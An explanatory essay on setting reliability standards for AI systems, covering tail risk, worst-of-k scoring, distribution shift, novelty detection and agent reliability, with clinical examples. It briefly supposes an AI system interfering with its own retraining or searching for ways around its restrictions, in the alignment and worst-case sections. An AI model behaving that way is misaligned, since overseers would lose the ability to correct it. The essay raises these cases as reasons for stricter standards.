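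CVaR is more informative than a percentile. X's 95th-percentile loss is zero, and would still be zero if the loss on the worst day were 100,000 instead of 1,000. CVaR, the average of the worst 5%, would rise to 20,008. But CVaR depends heavily on a few observations. If the clinic had observed X for 99 days and missed the bad one, it would have estimated a CVaR of about 8.

CVaR also adds little when every error counts the same. If each miss costs 1 and each correct answer 0, the CVaR is the error rate divided by α, capped at 1. A tail limit therefore becomes useful only if the clinic grades errors by severity or adds up losses over a day or a week.

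The same division gives a rough guarantee for groups that nobody listed. If a tool is wrong on 1% of all cases, a group that makes up 10% of cases can't have an error rate above 1% / 10%, or 10%, which it would reach only if every error fell in that group. For a group that makes up 1% of cases, the bound is 100%, so it guarantees nothing.

### The worst of several answers

A language model may answer the same question well once and badly the next time. Worst-of-*k* scoring measures this by taking *k* answers to each question, keeping the lowest score and averaging those scores over all questions. *Bridging the Knowledge-Action Gap by Evaluating LLMs in Dynamic Dental Clinical Scenarios* (2026) writes it as

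Worst@*k* = (1/*M*) × the sum, over *M* cases, of the lowest score among *k* sampled answers,

and applies it to 74 dental cases with ten answers each. For right-or-wrong answers, a model that gets a question right 75% of the time has a 32% chance of four right answers in a row and a 1% chance of sixteen.

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, used worst-of-*k* scoring in HealthBench, a test of 5,000 health conversations with marking criteria that doctors wrote. A 2025 survey, *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain*, reports that worst-case performance was a third lower than the average. In a separate test, described in *A Novel Evaluation Benchmark for Medical LLMs*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025) took ten answers to each of 60 clinical cases. When only the worst of the ten counted, the best model lost about a third of its score and two others lost about two-thirds. The best model, MedGPT, belongs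 to Medlinker, which employs several of the researchers. They ran the tests in May and June 2025, and newer models may be more consistent.

More recent health results mostly don't settle that. On *HealthBench-Psych* (2026), the mental-health part of HealthBench, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5 both averaged about 0.62 out of 1, and 0.40 to 0.42 on the hard conversations. These are averages over conversations, so they don't measure how much a model varies from one answer to the next. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that doctors rated GPT-5.5 Instant's answers above those of other doctors, and that the rate of health answers with a flagged factual problem fell by 71% in two months. That rate doesn't measure how serious the remaining problems are, which a patient would want to know.

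Outside medicine, *CARM* (2026) gives a newer example, using problems from recent years of a mathematics competition. One model it tested solved 70.4% of problems on average. Its score fell to 55.3% when all four sampled answers had to be right, and to 44.4% when all sixteen did. If the model had a 70.4% chance of solving each problem, the score for sixteen would have been only 0.4%. It must therefore solve many of the problems almost every time and be unreliable mainly on the rest. For a user, that is better than being equally unreliable on every problem, provided someone can tell which problems the model solves reliably.

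A worst-of-*k* score means little without *k*, because more attempts can only lower the score. How the test treats an attempt that produces no usable answer also matters. For tasks with numerical answers, *CausalDS* (2026), a test of data-analysis agents, calculates the worst of three losses only on tasks where all three runs were valid. It also reports how many tasks qualify, which is essential because an agent could otherwise improve its score by crashing on the hardest tasks.

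Sixteen attempts are also very few for a popular product. According to OpenAI, more than 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health. If each asked one question and one answer in 10,000 were dangerous (an invented rate), 23,000 people a week would get a dangerous answer. Sixteen attempts at a typical question would almost never produce one. *CARM* also rightly warns that worst-of-*k* doesn't measure robustness to unfamiliar or hostile inputs, because every attempt uses the same question. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) instead requires success on all of *k* reworded versions of a prompt. Qwen3-8B and GPT-4.1-mini looked about equally reliable when *k* was small, but GPT-4.1-mini was more reliable when *k* was large.

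### Every permitted input

The strictest requirement applies to each input in the operating domain, however rare:

for every permitted input *x*, the system's output on *x* satisfies a stated property.

Developers cannot test every possible input. Even for greyscale images of only 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 levels of brightness, the number of possible images has more than 24,000 digits. They therefore search for failures or try to prove that none exist.

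Adversarial testing is a search for cases in which the system fails. Testers might photograph lesions under poor lighting or with hair across them, or use a program that repeatedly makes the small pixel changes that most lower the melanoma score. One failure within the domain disproves the claim that the system meets its worst-case requirement. Finding none shows only that these testers didn't succeed with the methods and time they had, and someone with a better method might still find one.

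Formal verification is an attempt to prove the property mathematically for a whole set of inputs. A common approach replaces each pixel with a range of values and follows the ranges through the network. If one step calculates 2*a* − *b*, where *a* lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and *b* between 0.1 and 0.3, the result must lie between 0.5 and 1.1. If the lowest possible melanoma score after the last step is above the referral threshold, no permitted change to the photograph can make the tool clear that lesion.

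These ranges are often too wide, because the method assumes that *a* and *b* can take their least favourable values together even when no real photograph would produce both. The proof then fails, although the network may meet the requirement. An exact method can avoid this by considering the combinations of units being on or off, but 50 undecided units have more than 10¹⁵ combinations. Software can rule out many at once, though the work can still grow exponentially, so exact proofs about the largest networks are far from feasible.

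Besides the obstacle of size, a proof needs a precise property, and nobody can write a formula for "this photograph shows a melanoma". A developer can prove that small changes in brightness won't alter the tool's answer for a given photograph, but that proof can hold even when the answer is wrong.

A simple rule that filters the network's output is much easier to guarantee than the network's own behavior. The film company can attach a short program that removes every adult-rated film from the suggestions on a child's account. Engineers can check that program completely without understanding the network. The guarantee depends on correct age ratings and account settings, but both are easier to audit than a neural network.

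### When an average is enough

Guarantees like these take a lot of resources to establish, and some uses don't require them. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend, call a situation low-stakes when no single decision or small group of decisions matters much. In such a situation, only the system's average behaviour matters, over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it.

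The reason is that retraining can repair mistakes faster than they accumulate. When viewers' tastes change, the film system makes poor suggestions for a while, its developers train it on the new evenings, and it recovers. Under suitable conditions, its total shortfall, compared with an equally capable system that always acted as intended, grows no faster than

*C* × *L* × *d* × √*T*,

where *L* is the most that one decision can cost, *d* is the number of decisions before retraining takes effect, *T* is the total number of decisions and *C* is a constant. If *C* = 1, *L* = 1 and *d* = 10, the limit is 1,000 after 10,000 decisions, or 0.1 per decision. After a million decisions it is 0.01 per decision. But if one decision could cost 100,000, the limit after a million decisions would still be 1,000 per decision, which is no reassurance.

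The formula holds for convex problems, a mathematically simple class that doesn't include neural networks. The same pattern is reasonable to expect in neural networks, but it is unproven there. The argument also assumes that the developers can tell good decisions from bad ones and that the system can't interfere with its own retraining. If the developers can't tell good decisions from bad, things can get steadily worse through decisions that are each too minor for anyone to notice.

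The argument does not hold when a failure can't be undone. Retraining the system after it misses a melanoma may help later patients, but not the one whose cancer has spread. The clinic therefore needs a stricter limit on misses. If a system could cause a disaster affecting everyone, its first failure might leave nobody able to retrain it.

### Reasons to assume the worst

Even for high-stakes uses, people often argue that something will go wrong simply because it could. They may have several arguments for this, which don't all justify the same requirement.

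A worst-case requirement is most justified when someone is searching for the failure. If one prompt in a billion makes a chatbot explain how to build a weapon, a normal user will almost certainly never type it, but an attacker with enough time may find it, so the rarity of such prompts offers little protection. The same applies if the system itself is looking for ways around its restrictions. Patients at the clinic aren't trying to make the lesion tool fail, so it matters a great deal there whether the tool fails once in 100 patients or once in a million.

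Sometimes bad outcomes are common. If most of the networks that training could produce would rely on a hospital's tint, the developer will probably get one of them without intending to. This is a claim about probability, and evidence about how common such networks are could refute it. Many unlikely problems can also add up. With 100 independent problems, each with a 1% chance of occurring, the chance of at least one is 63%. In both cases, the developer should estimate how often things go wrong and limit that frequency.

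Cryptographers assume that an eavesdropper reads every message, because a method that works under that assumption also works when nobody is listening. Researchers may also work on unlikely disasters because their effort would make the most difference there. Both can be good reasons to choose a research problem, but neither shows that a disaster is likely or that a clinic should reject a tool just because a disaster can't be ruled out.

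### Three objections

Hardly any useful system gives the right answer on every permitted input. Some melanomas look exactly like harmless moles in a photograph, so a tool that never misses one would have to refer almost everyone. Forbidding all errors is therefore impractical for diagnosis as a whole, but it can be practical for some narrower rules. Wang and colleagues treat some errors as simply unsafe, such as giving codeine to a child. On questions about drugs that a patient must never take, the best of their six models scored only 0.92 out of 1. A separate program that checks each prescription against a list of forbidden combinations could block those errors every time if the list and the patient's record are complete. The standard can then set an acceptable rate for the remaining errors.

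A worst-case rule can also sacrifice a large benefit for a small one. Suppose tool D misses 5% of melanomas in a group with 99% of the cases and 8% in a group with the remaining 1%, while tool E misses 7.5% in both. Ranking the tools by their worst group favours E. But among 100,000 melanomas, E would miss 5 fewer than D in the small group and 2,475 more in the large one. Sagawa and colleagues describe a related danger in training, where preparing for too wide a range of conditions produces a model built for implausible ones. The remedy is to limit the miss rate in the worst group instead of ranking tools by it. If the clinic accepts a miss rate of at most 8% in any group, both tools pass, and D is the better choice because it does less total harm.

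The third objection is that helping the worst group can mean harming the others, which philosophers call levelling down. In its purest form, a tool finds 97% of melanomas in one group and 85% in another, and the developer satisfies a rule requiring equal results by reducing the first figure to 85%, which benefits nobody. A minimum for each group doesn't reward this, because lowering one group's score never raises another's.

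Training to raise the minimum can still have a similar effect. In one of Delzer and Bender's artificial tasks, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 1.8% to 50.3%, but the average over the four groups rose only from 51.1% to 61.3%. The two large groups must therefore have fallen from nearly 100% to about 72% at most. Because they made up 98% of the training images, overall accuracy on images in the same proportions would have dropped from about 98% to 72% or less. Another method, which generated altered images to fill out the small groups, reached 88.3% in the worst group with an average of 94.5%. Much of the loss therefore came from group DRO itself and was avoidable.

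A clinic can guard against levelling down by also limiting how far any group may fall below its current results. When no available method satisfies both limits, the clinic has to decide how much one group's loss counts against another's gain. Someone who gives extra weight to the worst-served patients may reasonably accept a somewhat lower average.

### Choosing the requirement

The right standard depends on who suffers the errors, how much their consequences vary and whether anyone can repair them. If errors are small, reversible and evenly spread, a standard for average performance is enough. If they may fall mostly on identifiable people, the standard should limit the error rate in the worst-affected group. If a few bad days could cause most of the harm, it should also limit the harm on those days. If one failure would be irrecoverable, or someone will be searching for a way to cause one,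 the standard should cover every permitted input and forbid a specific outcome that engineers can check for. If they can't check for it, they should narrow the system's domain or remove its ability to cause that outcome. If neither is possible and the failure would be catastrophic, good average performance doesn't justify deploying the system.

Most systems need more than one of these. With invented limits, the two examples might have the following.

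| Requirement | Lesion tool | Film system |
|---|---|---|
| Average | At most 20 needless referrals per 100 healthy patients | At most 5 failed evenings in 100 |
| Worst group | At most 3 misses per 100 melanomas in any skin-tone group | At most 10 failed evenings in 100 for speakers of any supported language |
| Tail | In the worst 5% of weeks, an average harm of no more than 300 false alarms | None |
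| Every permitted input | Never clear a patient whose doctor has recorded a suspected melanoma | Never suggest an adult-rated film on a child's account |

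## Setting a requirement for unfamiliar conditions

Limits on the average, the worst group and the worst weeks protect patients only if the test resembles conditions in the clinic. But clinics buy new cameras, take on different patients and see diseases missing from the test. Machine-learning researchers call this mismatch distribution shift, and data unlike the training data out-of-distribution. A standard should state how far performance may fall when conditions change, and what the system must do when they have changed too much.

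### How conditions change

The mix of cases can change. Suppose a lesion tool is right on 98% of easy cases and 70% of hard ones, so its accuracy is 95.2% when 10% of a clinic's cases are hard. If the clinic starts taking referrals from other doctors and 40% of its cases are hard, accuracy falls to 0.6 × 98% + 0.4 × 70% = 86.8%. The error rate almost triples, although the model is unchanged. The National Academies committee writes that this often happens when a hospital with many military veterans or rural patients uses software trained at a university hospital. A change in the mix is the easiest change to prepare for, because anyone who knows the accuracy on each type of case can calculate the overall accuracy for any mix.

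Inputs can look different even when the diseases stay the same, for example when a hospital buys another scanner. The National Academies committee mentions studies in which models trained on images from particular MRI scanners were less accurate on images from other machines.

The relation between the input and the right answer can also change. *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* (Jarvis, 2026) describes a model that has learned to associate a disease with an irrelevant marking on one hospital's X-rays. At a hospital that doesn't use the marking, the model could miss the disease. Sometimes the same image needs a new answer. If dermatologists decide to remove a type of mole that they used to leave alone, the tool should start referring patients it would have been right to clear last year. Checking the photographs wouldn't reveal this change, because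 they look the same as before.

Finally, a system may encounter entirely new kinds of cases. A tool built to recognize seven diseases may label an eighth as one of the seven, perhaps with high confidence.

### Accuracy on the line

Developers often choose the model with the best score on familiar data and hope it will also be the best elsewhere. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) provides some evidence that it will. The paper compared many models on everyday photographs, satellite images and wildlife pictures, and found that models with higher accuracy in familiar conditions usually had higher accuracy in unfamiliar ones. The relation was nearly linear, but it was weaker for some artificial distortions and for tissue samples from different hospitals.

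This pattern, called accuracy on the line, helps with choosing between models but doesn't mean that a model keeps its accuracy. If every model loses 20 percentage points at a new hospital, their ranking stays the same and the correlation is perfect. There are also exceptions to the pattern, as the title of *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) indicates. ("ID" means in-distribution, or familiar, and "OOD" means out-of-distribution.)

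A group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that includes Marzyeh Ghassemi has since shown that accuracy in familiar and unfamiliar conditions can be positively correlated overall but negatively correlated on most of the test cases. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 1,800 models to tell whether a chest X-ray showed any abnormality. The training images came from four public collections and the unfamiliar test images from a fifth. Across all 71,433 test images, the correlation between familiar and unfamiliar accuracy was 0.86. An algorithm then searched for a subset on which models with better familiar accuracy did worse, and found one of 55,000 images, about three-quarters of the total, with a correlation of −0.60.

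An invented example shows how both correlations can occur together.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at the original hospital | 90% | 80% |
| New hospital, three-quarters of patients | 70% | 72% |
| New hospital, the other quarter | 90% | 60% |
| New hospital, all patients | 75% | 69% |

Model A is better on average at both hospitals but worse for three-quarters of the patients at the new one. The example shows that the loss for those patients can be small. A correlation measures how consistently higher accuracy in familiar conditions goes with lower accuracy in unfamiliar ones, but not how many more patients get a wrong answer.

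In MIT's news article, Jarvis quotes Ghassemi as saying that the best average model "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data". In each of seven test settings, Salaudeen and colleagues looked for the largest subset on which the correlation was −0.3 or lower. It ranged from 6% of the test images in a task with sketches to 75% in the task with chest X-rays. These percentages are the sizes of the subsets, not error rates or shares of misdiagnosed patients. A correlation of −0.3 is also fairly weak, so the best average model need not be the worst on those subsets.

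The algorithm searched for images that reversed the relation, and the relation also reversed for models that had played no part in the search, including models with a different architecture. This suggests that the algorithm found more than noise. Randomly chosen images kept the strong positive correlation, and the images that models most often got wrong had a correlation near zero, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the reversal.

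The affected patients are harder to identify. Disorders of the lining around the lungs were only slightly more common in the chosen subset than among all the test images (68% against 61%), and a hospital couldn't tell which patients are affected from that alone. Salaudeen and colleagues are also more cautious in the conference abstract, where they write that the positive correlation "can be" an artifact of averaging, than in their preprint, where they write that it "often" is. Either claim gives a buyer reason to test the chosen model on its own patients and look at the results by group.

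### Writing the requirement

The first step is to declare the operating domain, which engineers often call the operational design domain. Certification in many fields requires this description, according to Christensen, Hoemann and colleagues (2026), but it is often incomplete. For road vehicles, developers usually build the domain from scenarios, such as merging onto a motorway in rain. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) instead defines it by parameters of the data. A lesion tool's domain could similarly specify the patient's age, the camera, image sharpness and body part.

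Christensen and colleagues propose a method for deriving the domain from existing data, which is useful when nobody wrote down the domain of a system that already exists. However, the method can only describe the conditions that the data cover, and the clinic still has to check that its patients fall within them.

A domain is more useful if software can check whether the system is inside it. The National Academies committee gives the example of a car that may drive itself only on motorways, in daylight and in good weather. It might use satellite positioning to check the road and a camera to check for fog. If the fog check relies on machine learning, it will sometimes miss fog, and the car will then drive outside its domain without warning. It is therefore better to define limits with facts that simple software can read, such as the camera's model number or the patient's date of birth.

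The next step is to list the foreseeable changes. The committee recommends having several teams write their requirements independently, because agreement between them is a sign that the requirements are sound. Developers also need to test changes in combination, since a new camera may work well on light skin and badly on dark skin. Testing every combination is rarely possible. Six conditions with five values each give 15,625 combinations, so developers have to assume that the system behaves sensibly between the points they tested.

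Developers can easily test a system on blurred or darkened copies of existing photographs, but the committee warns that simple changes to an image often can't reproduce real changes in conditions, such as different weather. Tests at outside sites are slower but include changes that nobody thought to simulate.

Each change also needs a limit, but limiting only the drop in performance can favor a mediocre tool. If sensitivity may fall by at most 2 points, a tool that goes from 90% to 89% passes and one that goes from 98% to 95% fails, although the second finds more melanomas in both places. The standard should therefore set a minimum sensitivity as well, based on the tolerable error rate. A lower minimum for unfamiliar conditions needs a justification, because a missed melanoma is just as harmful at a new clinic. It may be justified for a short period, or if the new clinic's patients would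 otherwise get worse care.

For the lesion tool, the result might look like this (all values invented).

| Change | Test | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| More patients over 70 | Recalculate from results by age | At most 3 misses per 100 melanomas for any plausible mix |
| New camera | Photograph the same lesions with both cameras | At most 1 more miss per 100 melanomas, and no more than 3 in total |
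| New clinic | Patients from three clinics that supplied no training data | At most 3 misses per 100 melanomas at each clinic |
| Blurred or dark photograph | Alter test photographs by known amounts | At most 3 misses per 100 melanomas among the photographs it accepts |
| Child, or photograph from a phone | Submit examples on purpose | No answer; a dermatologist sees the patient |

The last row specifies what happens outside the domain. The lesion tool can give no answer and pass the case to a person. A car that enters fog at 110 km/h can't just switch itself off, so its standard has to describe a safe response, such as slowing down and leaving the motorway.

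The film company can set a much looser requirement. If it launches in a new country, it might accept twice as many failed evenings for the first three months while the system learns local tastes. Only the rule about children's accounts has to hold from the first day.

### What outside tests find

External validation means testing a finished model on data from a source that supplied none of its training data. *MEL-IA* reports an external validation of a hospital system that classifies skin lesions. The developers first used cross-validation, which repeatedly trains a model on part of a data set and tests it on the rest. They then tested the system on HAM10000, a public collection of skin images from elsewhere.

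| | Cross-validation | Outside images |
|---|---|---|
| Melanoma sensitivity | 88% | 60% |
| Melanoma specificity | 95% | 98% |

The system went from missing 12 in 100 melanomas to missing 40. Its overall accuracy on the outside images was still 84%, presumably because most of them showed ordinary moles, and it recognised 94% of those. The paper describes this as "a reasonable level of robustness". That may be fair for naming every type of lesion, but a clinic couldn't safely use the system at this setting to decide who sees a dermatologist.

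Because specificity rose while sensitivity fell, part of the problem may be the threshold. The system had become less likely to classify a case as melanoma, and a lower threshold might recover some of the missed cases but cause more false alarms. A chest X-ray model in *NeuroPlast* had the opposite problem. It was trained on X-rays of children in Guangzhou, and its accuracy fell from 97.9% to 79.5% on images from Qatar and Bangladesh. It still found 99.4% of pneumonia cases but wrongly flagged about 41% of healthy patients. Its AUROC was 0.949, so it still ranked patients well, and a threshold chosen with local cases would probably help.

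Resetting the threshold isn't always enough. A skin model in the same paper, trained on images from Vienna, found only 45.2% of melanomas in its own data and 18.6% in images from Barcelona. A model that misses more than half the melanomas in its own data shouldn't be used at another hospital.

Other tools have kept their performance. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* describes PROVE-AI, a study that tested an open-source algorithm on 603 lesions from new patients. The researchers set the threshold beforehand, aiming for a sensitivity of 95%, and the algorithm detected 92 of 95 melanomas (96.8%). It also flagged about 318 of the 508 other lesions. Since 96% of the participants were White, the study can't show whether the result would hold for patients with darker skin.

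Reviews suggest that performance often drops on external data, by an amount that is hard to predict. *Artificial intelligence for fracture detection on computed tomography* found an average sensitivity of 94% in studies using internal test data and 85% in those using external data, while specificity was almost the same. Misses were therefore about two and a half times as common in external tests, although the two averages come from different studies of different tools. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* found worse external results overall in all six studies. One model's accuracy fell only from 92.3% to 91.1% at other hospitals, while another's specificity fell from 94% to 70% on older trauma patients. A clinic therefore can't replace a local test by subtracting a standard allowance from the vendor's figure.

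### Changes nobody listed

A list of foreseeable changes will always be incomplete, so a system also needs a way to recognise unfamiliar inputs. This is called novelty detection or out-of-distribution detection. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) treats it as part of the case for a system's safety throughout its life.

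A neural network converts each image into a list of numbers that represents its features. A novelty detector can measure how far a new image's numbers are from those of the training images and raise an alarm if the distance exceeds a threshold. Other detectors raise an alarm when the network's confidence is low. This can miss unfamiliar images, because networks are often highly confident in their wrong answers about them.

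Measuring distance can also fail to flag unfamiliar cases. The National Academies committee explains that networks learn only the features they need for their training task. If colour and outline were enough to separate melanomas from moles in training, the network may not represent surface texture. A new disease that differs from an ordinary mole only in texture would then get almost the same numbers as the mole, and the detector would classify it as familiar.

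Misleading cues make novel images harder to detect. *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2021) tested detectors at a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images. The detectors wrongly accepted 37% of ordinary novel images and 74% of those that shared a misleading cue with the training data. At the clinic, a new disease photographed with the usual camera against the usual background could be such a case.

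Suppose the clinic sees 10,000 lesions, 20 of which are a new disease. At the same threshold, a detector would flag 499 familiar lesions. It would also flag about 13 of the 20 new ones if it accepted 37% of them, but only about 5 if it accepted 74%. The clinic would have to decide whether finding 5 to 13 of the new cases is worth about 500 extra reviews.

Newer methods haven't solved the problem in medicine. *OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) tested 24 methods on 14 medical data sets, which included tissue samples, surgical videos and brain scans. The methods that work best on everyday photographs were often not the best on medical images, so a vendor can't rely on a general ranking. The study separates changes in appearance, such as smoke during surgery, from new content, which can be subtle or obvious. For a model trained on scans of healthy brains and brains with Alzheimer's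 disease, a scan showing stroke damage is subtly new, and a heart scan is obviously new. A standard should specify which kind a detector must catch, because a detector that rejects heart scans may still accept brain scans that show stroke damage.

A good classifier isn't necessarily good at detecting unfamiliar inputs. *A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems* (Corso, 2023) summarises a comparison of more than 500 models in which five properties were largely independent of one another: accuracy on familiar data, robustness to small changes, resistance to manipulation, calibration and detection of unfamiliar inputs. Each property therefore needs its own test.

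Engineers can test novelty detection by leaving one disease out of training, checking whether the detector flags it, and repeating this with other diseases. But even a thorough test predicts performance on future novelties only if they resemble the diseases left out, and the National Academies committee points out that nobody can check this before the system is in use. Collecting more novel examples doesn't solve the problem, because developers will usually want to train on them, and then they are no longer novel.

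A requirement to "detect 99% of unforeseen cases" is therefore impossible to verify in advance. The clinic can instead require a detection rate on specific diseases that an independent team has kept from the developer. It should also assume that the detector will sometimes fail, and limit the harm by having a doctor see any patient whose lesion keeps growing, whatever the detector's result.

### Does a general-purpose model have a domain?

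A lesion tool accepts photographs of skin, but general-purpose language models accept almost any text, and many also accept images. Their users usually don't know exactly what was in the training data, so they can't tell which inputs are unfamiliar. Salaudeen and colleagues had this problem when they repeated their analysis with models that handle both images and text. They found positive correlations, from 0.62 to 1.00, but didn't take them as evidence of robustness, because the models might have trained on all of the test collections, many of which are public, or on none of them, which would make every image unfamiliar.

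Broad training probably makes fewer things unfamiliar. In the comparison Corso describes, adapting large pretrained models was among the best ways to improve all five properties at once. But breadth doesn't remove the problem. *OODBench* (2026) tested ten leading models that handle images and text. One scored 85% on familiar images, 48% on a set of unfamiliar ones and 40% on a harder set, where guessing would score 50%. A score below guessing suggests that the images systematically mislead such models, so 40% isn't a good estimate for unfamiliar images in general. *OODBench* also argues that larger models won't automatically overcome the difficulty, but results from one set of models can't settle a prediction about future ones.

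The National Academies committee wrote that meaningful safety metrics are nearly impossible to develop for a model that can't recognise when it is outside its domain. On that view, a general-purpose model by itself has no domain on which to base a strict standard.

A particular use of the model can still have a defined domain. For example, a pharmacy could offer a chatbot that answers adults' questions about 200 listed medicines, in English, and passes everything else to a pharmacist. The pharmacy can test it on real customers' questions and set limits for misspelled names, unusual doses and newly approved drugs. It can define this domain without knowing the training data, because the domain is a rule about which questions the chatbot may answer.

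The rule won't make every permitted question familiar. A customer may ask about a listed medicine but mention a rare illness, or leave out that she is pregnant. The software that decides whether a question is within the domain may also be a language model and make mistakes. So although a declared use makes testing possible, it protects less well than a list of approved cameras. When a wrong answer could kill someone, the pharmacy should narrow the domain further, for example by letting the chatbot quote only approved dosage instructions and sending every question about an individual patient to a pharmacist.

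## Setting standards for agents that carry out long tasks

The pharmacy's chatbot only answers questions. An agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task in a series of steps, such as searching a database, filling in a form or sending an email. It can go wrong at any step, and may have cancelled an appointment or spent money before anyone notices.

### From single steps to whole tasks

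Suppose the clinic buys an agent to arrange its referrals (an invented example). For each patient, the agent finds the record, reads the notes, looks for a free appointment, books it and sends a letter, which takes about 100 small steps. If the steps are independent and any mistake ruins the task, then

chance of completing the task = (accuracy per step)^(number of steps).

At 99% accuracy per step, the agent completes about 37% of its 100-step tasks (0.99¹⁰⁰). To complete 95% of them, it needs to be about 99.95% accurate per step, or make one mistake in about 2,000 steps instead of one in 100. A vendor could therefore advertise "99% accurate" actions for an agent that fails most patients.

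Long tasks seem to be harder for agents than the individual steps involved. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), from METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, reported that agents often struggled more with stringing actions together than with the skills needed for any single action.

The formula still gives a poor forecast, because agents can notice and repair their mistakes, and because mistakes may cluster in certain tasks. With 99% accuracy per step, the booking agent completes about 95% of its tasks if it repairs 95% of its mistakes, because only 0.05% of steps then do lasting damage. With the same accuracy, if all its mistakes occur in the hardest tenth of tasks, it completes the other nine-tenths without a mistake.

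Some evidence suggests that agents can recover from errors. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) made tools fail with a probability of 20%, and most models lost little accuracy. But a failed tool usually returns an error message, while an agent that has booked the wrong patient gets none. Some mistakes, such as sending a letter to the wrong person, can't be undone even if the agent notices them. Behaviour can also get worse during a long session. Rabanser and colleagues note that Microsoft limited the length of Bing chatbot conversations in 2023 after long ones led to invented facts and hostile replies. An agent's accuracy per step in a short test may therefore not hold in a long task.

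The clinic should therefore set its target for completed referrals and test the agent on whole referrals. Accuracy per step still helps the engineers find which step to fix.

### One success in eight, or eight out of eight

An agent may succeed at a task today and fail at the same task tomorrow. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) complains that many researchers nevertheless report a score from a single run. Two measures use repeated runs. Pass@*k* is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at the same task succeeds, and pass^*k* is the chance that all *k* succeed. For a task with a success probability *p*,

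pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k* and pass^*k* = *p*^*k*,

and an agent's score is the average over all tasks. Pass^*k* is the right-or-wrong version of the worst-of-*k* scoring that researchers use for answers.

Two agents can both succeed 80% of the time in different ways. An erratic agent has an 80% chance of success on every task, while a steady agent always succeeds on four-fifths of the tasks and always fails the rest.

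| | Erratic agent | Steady agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 80% | 80% |
| Pass@8 | 99.9997% | 80% |
| Pass^8 | 17% | 80% |

A programmer who can automatically test eight versions of a program and keep one that passes should look at pass@*k*. By that measure, the erratic agent solves almost all of her problems, while the steady one leaves a fifth unsolved. This works only because checking takes little effort and a failed attempt does no harm. In contrast, an agent that tried eight times to pay the same refund could pay the customer eight times.

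Pass^*k* is more relevant when the same task recurs often and nobody checks the result, as with a nightly transfer of patient records. The steady agent is then the better choice, provided someone finds out which tasks it can't do. If it always fails on patients with two surnames, staff can book those patients by hand.

Estimates of pass^*k* from a small number of trials are easy to misread. *AgentWorld* (2026) describes an agent that succeeded in 8 of 10 trials, gives its pass^8 as 2.2%, and interprets this as the chance that eight users in a row all have a good experience. If the agent's true success rate were 80%, that chance would be 17%. The 2.2% comes from the usual way of estimating pass^*k*, which is to divide the number of ways to choose *k* of the successes by the number of ways to choose *k* of the trials, here 1/45. This estimate is correct on average over many repeats of the whole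 test, but with ten trials and *k* = 8 it can only be 0%, 2.2%, 20% or 100%. Setting a limit on pass^8 therefore requires far more than ten trials per task.

Eight users will also usually bring eight different tasks. If the tasks are random, the steady agent's chance of completing all eight is 17% too. Pass^*k* measures how repeatable the results are, and the ordinary average is still the right way to estimate how many users an agent will fail.

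Real agents fall somewhere between these two. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports GPT-5's results on software tasks that take a skilled person 90 minutes to 3 hours. The 2025 model succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. With a 50% chance of success on every task, it would have succeeded six times out of six on fewer than 2% of them. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) sorts tasks into the same three groups, which is more useful to a buyer than a single score because each group needs a different remedy.

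Newer models also fail repeatedly on some kinds of task. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage data analysis, gave agents three attempts at each task. In its "divert" category, 11 of 13 agents solved no task on all three attempts (a pass^3 of zero), and the best did so on only 11.1% of tasks. In the "stop" category, GPT-6 Astra's pass^3 equalled its pass@3 (the share of tasks solved at least once), so it solved each task either all three times or never. Running an agent again won't help much in either case.

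A high pass@*k* with a low average shows that a model can solve a task but doesn't do so consistently. Developers may hope that more training will make it consistent, but *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) points out that pass@*k* neither predicts nor limits how well a model will do after more training. A buyer therefore shouldn't treat a high pass@*k* as a guarantee that the next version will be more reliable.

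### The Princeton reliability study

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University have made the broadest attempt so far to measure reliability separately from average success. They took four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power and defined twelve metrics for them.

| Dimension | What the metrics measure |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use the same mix of actions, take them in the same order and cost about the same |
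| Robustness | How much accuracy remains when tools fail, when data formats or tool interfaces change, and when the user rewords the request |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate, whether confidence is higher on tasks that succeed, and a Brier score that combines the two |
| Safety | The share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rule, and how severe the violations are when it does |

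Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used two benchmarks: GAIA, with 165 tasks that involve browsing the web and working with files, and τ-bench, in which an agent handles customers' requests to an airline. They used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the other 24. They ran each task five times, and also tried five rewordings of each request. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100.

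Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability improved only a little. The reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. Models that could solve a task often did not solve it on every run, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action on each run but in a different order. Many models handled broken tools well but did worse when a user reworded a request.

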